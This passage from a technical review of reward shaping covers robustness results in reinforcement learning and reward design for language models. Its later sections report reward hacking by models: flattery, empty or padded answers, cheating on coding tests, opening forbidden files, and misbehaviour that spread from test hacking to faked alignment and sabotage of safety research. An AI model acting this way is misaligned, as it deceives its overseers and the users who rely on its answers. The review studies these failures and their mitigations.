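Without retraining, an agent's robustness depends on the policy it has already learned. The arm that kept away from hidden pillars coped with larger ones, and the humanoid trained with a Lyapunov reward coped with a heavier load. However, those rewards were meant to change the best policy. Shaping that leaves the best policy the same, or nearly the same, can still affect robustness by changing what the agent experiences while it learns.

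*From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares four reward schedules for agents trained from scratch. Some agents received only the sparse task reward, and some received a dense reward that added a potential based on distance to the goal. Others switched early in training, either from sparse to dense or from dense to sparse. The agents that switched from sparse to dense did best in both a first-person maze, tested with three wall textures they had never seen, and a cross-shaped maze that added a new goal at test time. The table gives final scores for the cross-shaped maze and for three tasks without such a change. The ranges cover three switching times, all within roughly the first quarter of training.

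| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Sparse, then dense | Dense, then sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross maze, hardest goal | 57.3 | 57.5 | 57.6–63.6 | 54.5–57.3 |
| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 21.9–25.8 | 16.1–17.6 |
| Robot arm | 0 | 64.2 | 65.5–94.2 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 142.5 | 139.7 | 63.4–168.9 | 130.6–142.4 |

Park and colleagues attribute the advantage to exploration. Agents with the dense reward headed for the goal from the start and saw less of the maze, while agents with the sparse reward explored widely and then used what they had learned after the switch to the dense reward. This is plausible, but the results depend heavily on when the switch happens. The lunar lander did better than with either reward alone when the switch came at the latest time, and much worse when it came at the middle one.

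They also argue that switching leads to flatter solutions, where small changes to the network's weights do less harm. The evidence for this is uneven. The robot arm trained only on the sparse reward had the flattest solution, but it never reached its target.

Pan, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SA-VLA*, found that a sparse reward can damage robustness. They took a pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning on a small sample of simulated scenes with shifted cameras or starting positions. The sparse reward signalled only success, while the dense one also rewarded the robot for approaching the object, moving it to its destination and then backing away.

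| Model | Fine-tuning | Success in shifted scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 81.0% |
| With added spatial features | none | 83.25% |
| With added spatial features | sparse reward | 77.5% |
| With added spatial features | dense reward | 83.0% |
| With added spatial features | dense reward and guided exploration | 83.75% |

Fine-tuning with the sparse reward lowered the model's performance by almost six percentage points, while fine-tuning with the dense reward barely changed it. The dense reward therefore preserved the model's robustness without improving it. The differences of half a point or less mean little because each setting used only two random seeds.

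The two studies' results differ because one trained its agents from scratch and the other started with a pretrained robot model. An agent that starts from scratch has to explore its surroundings, and a dense reward can end this exploration too soon. The pretrained model had already learned a lot about where objects are and how to reach them. Pan and colleagues argue that a sparse reward gives noisy updates, which overwrite this learning and favour visual cues that work only from familiar viewpoints. A dense reward makes the updates steadier. In both studies, the sparse reward alone was a poor choice, and the best agents finished training with a dense one.

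The dense rewards also differ, because Park and colleagues used a potential with the discount factor, while Pan and colleagues rewarded the plain change in distance and switched the measure between phases. Their robot earns reward for approaching the object in one phase and for moving away in another. It could accumulate reward by repeating the two phases if nothing prevented it, but the program has rules against switching between them rapidly. Neither study counted collisions or damage, so higher success in new conditions does not show that the agents behaved more safely there.

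### Errors in the task reward

The task reward may also be wrong. Reward-robust methods define a set of rewards that might be the true one and train the agent to maximise its return under the worst of them. A second program, the adversary, searches the set for that worst reward.

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, observed that much of this search is wasted. Two rewards that differ only by a potential rank all policies the same, so moving from one to the other doesn't make the test harder, but random errors in the estimates still push the adversary back and forth between them. The researchers therefore kept only one reward from each equivalent family, which substantially raised the worst-case return on a small grid.

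For larger tasks, they train a network to find a potential Φ, subtract γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the reward, and train the agent on the remainder with PPO. This is ordinary potential-based shaping, since subtracting a potential is the same as adding its negative, so any benefit has to come from easier learning.

Without errors in the reward, the method raised average returns on all eight tasks, by 9% to 108% depending on the task and the version. To test robustness, Liu and colleagues added random errors to the training reward of simulated walking robots, so that walking backwards could also earn reward. They then scored the robots on the original reward. With large errors, a two-legged walker scored −188 with the method and −260 without it. When they added the removed part back in four equal steps, the score fell each time. This is good evidence that removing it helped, but the walker had scored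 about 3,400 without errors, so both versions had essentially failed.

Liu and colleagues proved that keeping one reward per family leaves the worst-case return unchanged, provided that the potential is zero in the starting state. Their introductory example breaks this condition. Two actions lead to the same state, and the reward for each can be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case is 0 for every policy, because both rewards could be 0. If the designer represents each family by the reward pair whose second entry is 0, the first entry runs from −1 to 1. Always taking the first action then has a worst case of −1, while always taking the second still has 0, so the simplification creates a preference for the second action. In practice, the researchers add a training term that pushes the starting potential towards zero.

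### An opponent that learns

An opponent can also change the conditions an agent faces. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) tested shaping as a defence on a 6 × 6 grid. The agent had to reach the opposite corner while an opponent, also trained by Q-learning, earned a reward for colliding with it. The agent could see neighbouring cells, and a collision reduced its reward by 100. The table gives collision rates after 2,000 episodes, averaged over 50 runs.

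| Defence | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.41 |
| Potential based on distance to the goal | 0.05 |
| Potential based on past collisions in each cell | 0.30 |
| Rule against moving into the opponent's cell | 0.00 |

The rule prevented collisions, but the agent kept dodging and failed to reach the goal. The distance potential reduced collisions and let the agent finish its task. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues attribute the collision-based potential's weaker result to the opponent's movement, which soon makes past collision rates outdated.

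The printed formulas suggest another explanation. The collision-based potential multiplies the chance of no collision by the reward in that cell. Since this reward is −1 in ordinary cells, the safest cells get the lowest potential. The distance potential also has the wrong sign as printed, so it would reward the agent for moving away from the goal. If the program reversed only one of these signs, the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of information makes a better defence.

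The researchers then used a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of events in a mathematical model of the agent's behaviour. With the distance potential, the modelled agent had a 10% chance of reaching the goal within 100 steps. With either of the other defences, or with none, the chance was zero. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues concluded that none of the agents was safe.

Even the low collision rate applies only to an opponent that learned alongside the agent. Potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria between two learners but can change which equilibrium they reach, so the agent may have settled into a pattern that this opponent had not learned to exploit. A stricter test would freeze the agent's policy and train a new opponent against it.

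## Auxiliary rewards in the training of language models

Developers of large language models usually combine a main score for each response with smaller terms for its length, format, style or reasoning, and they change the mixture from one version to the next. Few of these smaller terms are potential-based, so most can change which response gets the highest total reward.

### Why most additions carry no guarantee

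Text generation can be described in the same terms as grids and robots. Yang and colleagues define the state as the prompt plus the text written so far, an action as the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode as one complete response. Each new state is the old text with the new token added, so the transitions are deterministic. Developers almost always set γ to 1 and give the main reward once, at the end of the response.

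The main reward is already a stand-in for what the developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes how each common source of this reward falls short. A reward model trained on people's choices reduces many values to one number, and may favour an authoritative tone because people tended to approve of it. An AI judge passes on its own biases. A program that checks final answers doesn't check the reasoning behind them, so a lucky guess scores as well as an answer reached by sound reasoning.

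A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Responses above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. A proper potential adds the same total to every response because they all start from the same prompt, so it cancels out in the comparison. A bonus at the end of the response can influence GRPO only if it differs between responses, and then it can also change which response is best.

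*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) gives a typical example, from training a model to follow instructions in Indic languages:

R = R_task + 0.3 R_lang − 0.3 R_rep

R_task is the share of the prompt's instructions that the response satisfies, R_lang is the share of words in the right script, and R_rep measures repetition. A response that satisfies two of four instructions in the right script scores 0.8, while one that satisfies three in the wrong script scores 0.75. The developers may well want this order, but it depends on the weight of 0.3 on R_lang, and a weight of 0.2 would reverse it.

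Each term in such a sum also adds to the reward independently of the others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reward for a tool-using model that added points for grounding an answer in evidence, whether or not the answer was correct. The paper calls this "a reward that describes a good agent without requiring one", though it improved behaviour compared with rewarding correctness alone.

A few methods do use potentials. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential that rewards each token for bringing the response closer to its end. Because these rewards telescope, a short response earns no more from them in total than a long one, whereas a direct bonus for brevity would give the short one more.

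### Higher reward, fewer correct answers

Fixed weights can cause problems even when every term rewards something useful. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the required format and a controlled length. Between training steps 35 and 40, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 because the format and length rewards together rose from about 1.19 to 1.88, out of a possible 2.

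A correct, short and well-formatted response still earns the most, 3 points, so the problem lay in learning rather than in which response was optimal. If a group contains one correct response that misses the format and length requirements and seven wrong responses that meet both, the correct response earns 1 point and the others earn 2, so the update makes the correct one less likely. Once all eight responses are wrong but meet both requirements, they earn the same reward, and the comparison no longer favours any of them.

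Yuan and colleagues' remedy raises the weight of any reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates or stops improving. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
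| adjusted weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Fixed weights look best by the mean, although the model solved fewer problems than before training. Whether this decline occurs depends on the starting point. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base began at 8.5% accuracy and reached 15.9% with fixed weights and 18.6% with adjusted weights.

Giving a reward term more weight does not reliably improve the quality it measures. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models learned to write process models, which are structured descriptions of workflows. A Llama model's syntax score was 0.926 without extra weight on syntax, but 0.662 when syntax received 60% of the weight. A Qwen model responded more as intended, but always with side effects on other qualities.

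### A reward that favoured flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that included fresher data and a different use of memory. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that the combination may have contributed to the flattery. It believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases,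 but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI describes no experiment that removed only the ratings, so they are a likely but unproven contributor.

Adding a reward can weaken the influence of an existing one even if the existing reward's weight stays the same. Suppose an honest response scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of 0.3, they favour the flattering response by 0.12, which is less than the main signal's 0.2 margin for the honest one. If another change also adds 0.12 in favour of flattery, the flattering response wins. A developer who tested each change separately would have found the honest response ahead both times and could have missed the changes' combined harm. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI does not give its reward weights.

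The checks before launch had a similar bias. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and looked at measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just used as a reward. None of the launch tests measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the trial users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

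### Goblins outside their personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more common. Later models used such creatures in metaphors even more often. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Per response, it used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

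The developers compared training responses to the same tasks with and without the creature words, such as "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to responses with the words. The designers wanted to reward playful language and did not know they were also rewarding these words.

This reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. As creature words became more common in those responses, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the personality. A language model uses the same network for all prompts, so an update that makes a metaphor more likely in one setting can make it more likely elsewhere. This spread doesn't follow from the theory of optimal policies, in which the prompt is part of the state and a reward given only under one kind of prompt leaves the best response to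 every other prompt unchanged.

Later training could then reinforce the habit, because developers often reuse a model's responses as training examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the words.

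The evidence here is stronger than in the flattery case because OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks and tracked the words during training. Even so, OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. If a style reward slightly favoured overconfident advice, the habit might spread in the same way and take much longer to find, because overconfidence is harder to count than mentions of goblins.

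### Putting a ceiling on the score

Some developers leave an imperfect reward model as it is and limit how much the policy can gain from its highest scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call their version Preference as Reward:

r_RL = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

Here r is the reward model's score for a response, and r_ref is its score for a reference response to the same prompt, written by the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. The result, which lies between 0 and 1, is the probability, according to the reward model, that the new response is better than the reference. By default, Fu and colleagues average this probability over ten references.

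A response that scores the same as the reference receives a reward of 0.5. One that scores 2 points higher receives 0.88, 4 points higher 0.98, and 6 points higher 0.998. The first 2 points therefore add 0.38 to the reward, while going from 4 to 6 adds only about 0.016. The reward model is least trustworthy at very high scores, because the policy may have found responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

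Preference as Reward preserves the order of two responses to the same prompt but changes how strongly training favours the higher-scoring one. That strength matters because training also penalises the policy for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is η times the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become, and Fu and colleagues set η to 0.005 in their main comparison. The best policy for the reward minus this penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/η) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With Preference as Reward, the multiplier for a response with a lead of 6 is about e³·¹, or 22, times the multiplier for one with a lead of 4, whereas with raw scores it is e⁴⁰⁰ times as large.

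The ceiling does little against a flaw that can be exploited for rewards well below it. If flattery gives an otherwise average response a lead of 2, the policy still gains 0.38 in reward by flattering.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO and compared several ways of limiting reward hacking. The table shows how often, after correcting for length, DeepSeek-V3, another language model, preferred the trained model's responses to those from before reinforcement learning.

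| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| raw score | 0.1% |
| score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| score from five averaged reward models | 60.7% |
| score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% |

Clipping also bounds the reward and failed completely, so a bound alone is clearly not enough. The clipping limits move with the running mean, so the policy may always have been able to gain by scoring above its recent average.

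The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% also exaggerates the benefit. All the results come from the end of one pass through the data, when the model trained on raw scores had already collapsed. Fu and colleagues say that their method does little to improve the best version a run produces. It mainly keeps the model good for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training. Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B also collapsed when trained on raw scores, but Qwen3-4B-Base did not, and the method made less difference there. The benefit was also smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. This fits Fu and colleagues' explanation that bounded rewards help mainly by steadying the critic's estimates.

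### Rewards for single steps of reasoning

A single score at the end of a long argument doesn't show where the argument went wrong, so a process reward model scores each step. Such models are good at picking the best of many finished answers, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported trying them without success when it trained its reasoning model R1. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame such training problems on the usual practice of adding up the step rewards.

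Suppose a response starts with three steps of general thinking and then makes a mistake in the solution. The table shows invented scores for each step and the undiscounted return from that step onwards.

| Step | Score | Return with a sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.9 | 2.3 | −0.6 |
| 2, thinking | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 3, thinking | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 4, correct calculation | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
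| 5, mistake | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 6, follows from the mistake | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

If step scores are summed, the thinking steps have positive returns and the attempt at a solution has negative ones, so the model learns to think at length and never solve anything. It could also earn another 0.9 by adding a fourth thinking step. Cheng and colleagues use the lowest score instead of the sum. Every step up to the worst one then gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. Extra steps cannot raise the minimum, so the model can no longer increase its reward by padding.

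To use this rule with ordinary training code, they multiply each step's score rᵢ by a weight:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

The weights add up to 1, and when T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. With T = 0.1, the value they used, the transformed scores in the example add up to about −0.59, close to the true minimum of −0.6.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the sum of its step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. When the minimum step score was used instead, the best saved version reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% of a model trained only on whether its final answers were correct. Training with step scores also needed only about 30% as many training steps as training on final answers alone to reach the same accuracy on one of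 the benchmarks.

Taking the minimum of the step scores delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At training step 270, the scores from the process reward model rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The language model had learned to reply "Thank you" or leave the response empty. The process reward model evaluates text from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores without taking into account that nothing followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone. When they also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems, training stayed stable and average accuracy rose to 53.3%.

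Checking final answers was not a complete safeguard either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards in another model, it began to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer-checking program accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Treating such responses as wrong hardly helped, because the model began to repeat itself in ways that the repetition test missed.

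A potential that estimates how well the response is going would also remove the gain from padding, because a step that leaves the estimate unchanged earns no reward. *TACO* (2026) uses rewards of this form to train a tool-using model, but treats the invariance theorem as support for the design rather than a guarantee, because its estimates are approximate and GRPO rescales the rewards across whole responses. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) likewise uses the potential as a guide to what good step rewards should look like, because the true values are unknown.

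### Penalties for detected hacking

Developers can also try to detect hacking and subtract a penalty from the reward. *hacktrace* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B on coding problems with the reward R − λψ, where R is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and ψ is a monitor's score for cheating, from 0 to 1. A large penalty of λ = 10 reduced cheating to 1.5% of attempts with the best monitor, while weak penalties did not suppress it. Weak penalties may fail because cheating can still receive a positive reward. If a cheating response passes the tests and the monitor gives it a score of 0.3, it receives 0.7 with λ = 1 but −2 with λ = 10.

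A heavy penalty also reduces the reward for honest work. At λ = 10, an honest solution with a score of 0.05 loses half its reward. Even so, the share of attempts that were honest and passed a set of hidden tests rose from 3–6% without a penalty to 16–17% with it.

How well penalties reduce reward hacking depends heavily on their design. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that simple penalties mostly failed, while some carefully designed ones reduced hacking to its level before training.

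Some penalties rely on the network's internal activity instead of its text. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B the task of combining numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range that contained the target, and the target itself was in a file that the model was not allowed to open. A correct solution on the nth attempt earned 0.8 + 0.2/n, so opening the file was an easy way to get the full reward. The target was also always the lowest number in the range, which gave the model a permitted shortcut.

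In one version of the penalty, the researchers compared the network's activity at permitted and forbidden file requests and found a direction that separated them. For each response, the program compared the strongest reading along this direction with those of other responses to the same prompt. It subtracted up to 0.4 from the reward for each standard deviation above the group's average and added reward for readings below the average. The researchers then tested the models, which had not been trained on chess, on chess puzzles with a forbidden file of solutions. The ranges in the table cover different versions of the penalty.

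| Training on the number task | Opened file, numbers | Solved without it, numbers | Opened file, chess | Solved without it, chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | about 15% | – | 30% | 26% |
| task reward only | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| task reward and internal penalty | near 0% | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 48–71% |

Both cheating and restraint carried over to chess, so transfer can also help the developer. The high success rate on the number task is less impressive than it looks, because the model may just have learned to aim for the lowest number. Discarding the responses that opened the file worked in only one of three runs, and a penalty based on a random direction did not work at all.

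Fel and colleagues trained language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the models became more sycophantic although very few of the examples looked sycophantic on their own. Penalising individual answers had about the same effect as slowing down the training, reducing both sycophancy and the gains in ability. They also penalised how strongly the model's preference between two answers depended on an internal direction associated with sycophancy, which stopped the increase in sycophancy while keeping the gains in ability.

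Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, repair models after training. They compare a model's responses before and after reinforcement learning, infer a reward that would explain the change, and split it into many internal features. Features that are unusually active in known examples of hacking form one part of the reward, R_hack, and the rest form R_clean. Further training can then use

R_clean − η R_hack

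Suppose a long-winded response scores 3 from clean features and 2 from hacking features, while a concise one scores 3.5 and 0. The long-winded response scores higher under the original reward, by 5 to 3.5. Under the new reward with η = 1, the concise one scores higher, by 3.5 to 1. Beigi and colleagues report that their repairs significantly reduced hacking and kept the models' abilities within 3% of the original. But the method needs examples of each kind of hacking, so it offers little protection against kinds that nobody has noticed yet.

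A penalty on detected misconduct can also teach a model to conceal it, as Yang and colleagues warn.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that the effects of learning to hack coding tests can spread to a model's other behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the findings, saying that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

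Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution could not pass, and included hints on how to cheat. They measured misbehaviour in unrelated situations, for example whether the model would frame a colleague to gain influence. Misbehaviour rose as the models began to cheat, but did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat.

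The wording of the prompt made a large difference. In some runs, the prompt stated that cheating was acceptable in this setting, and those models still learned to cheat but misbehaved elsewhere about as much as models that never learned to cheat. The reward was the same with or without this statement, so the reward alone does not determine what else a model learns. This remedy may not work for every model, since another replication found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny also tried first training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as acceptable. The model described cheating more favourably, but after learning to cheat it misbehaved even more than models without that preparation.

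These experiments provide only indirect evidence about penalties, because Jose and Stastny produced models that did not cheat by closing the loopholes in the tests instead of penalising their use. A penalty that keeps a model from ever learning to cheat might also prevent the wider misbehaviour, but their results are no reason to expect the same of a penalty that starts late or misses some of the cheating.
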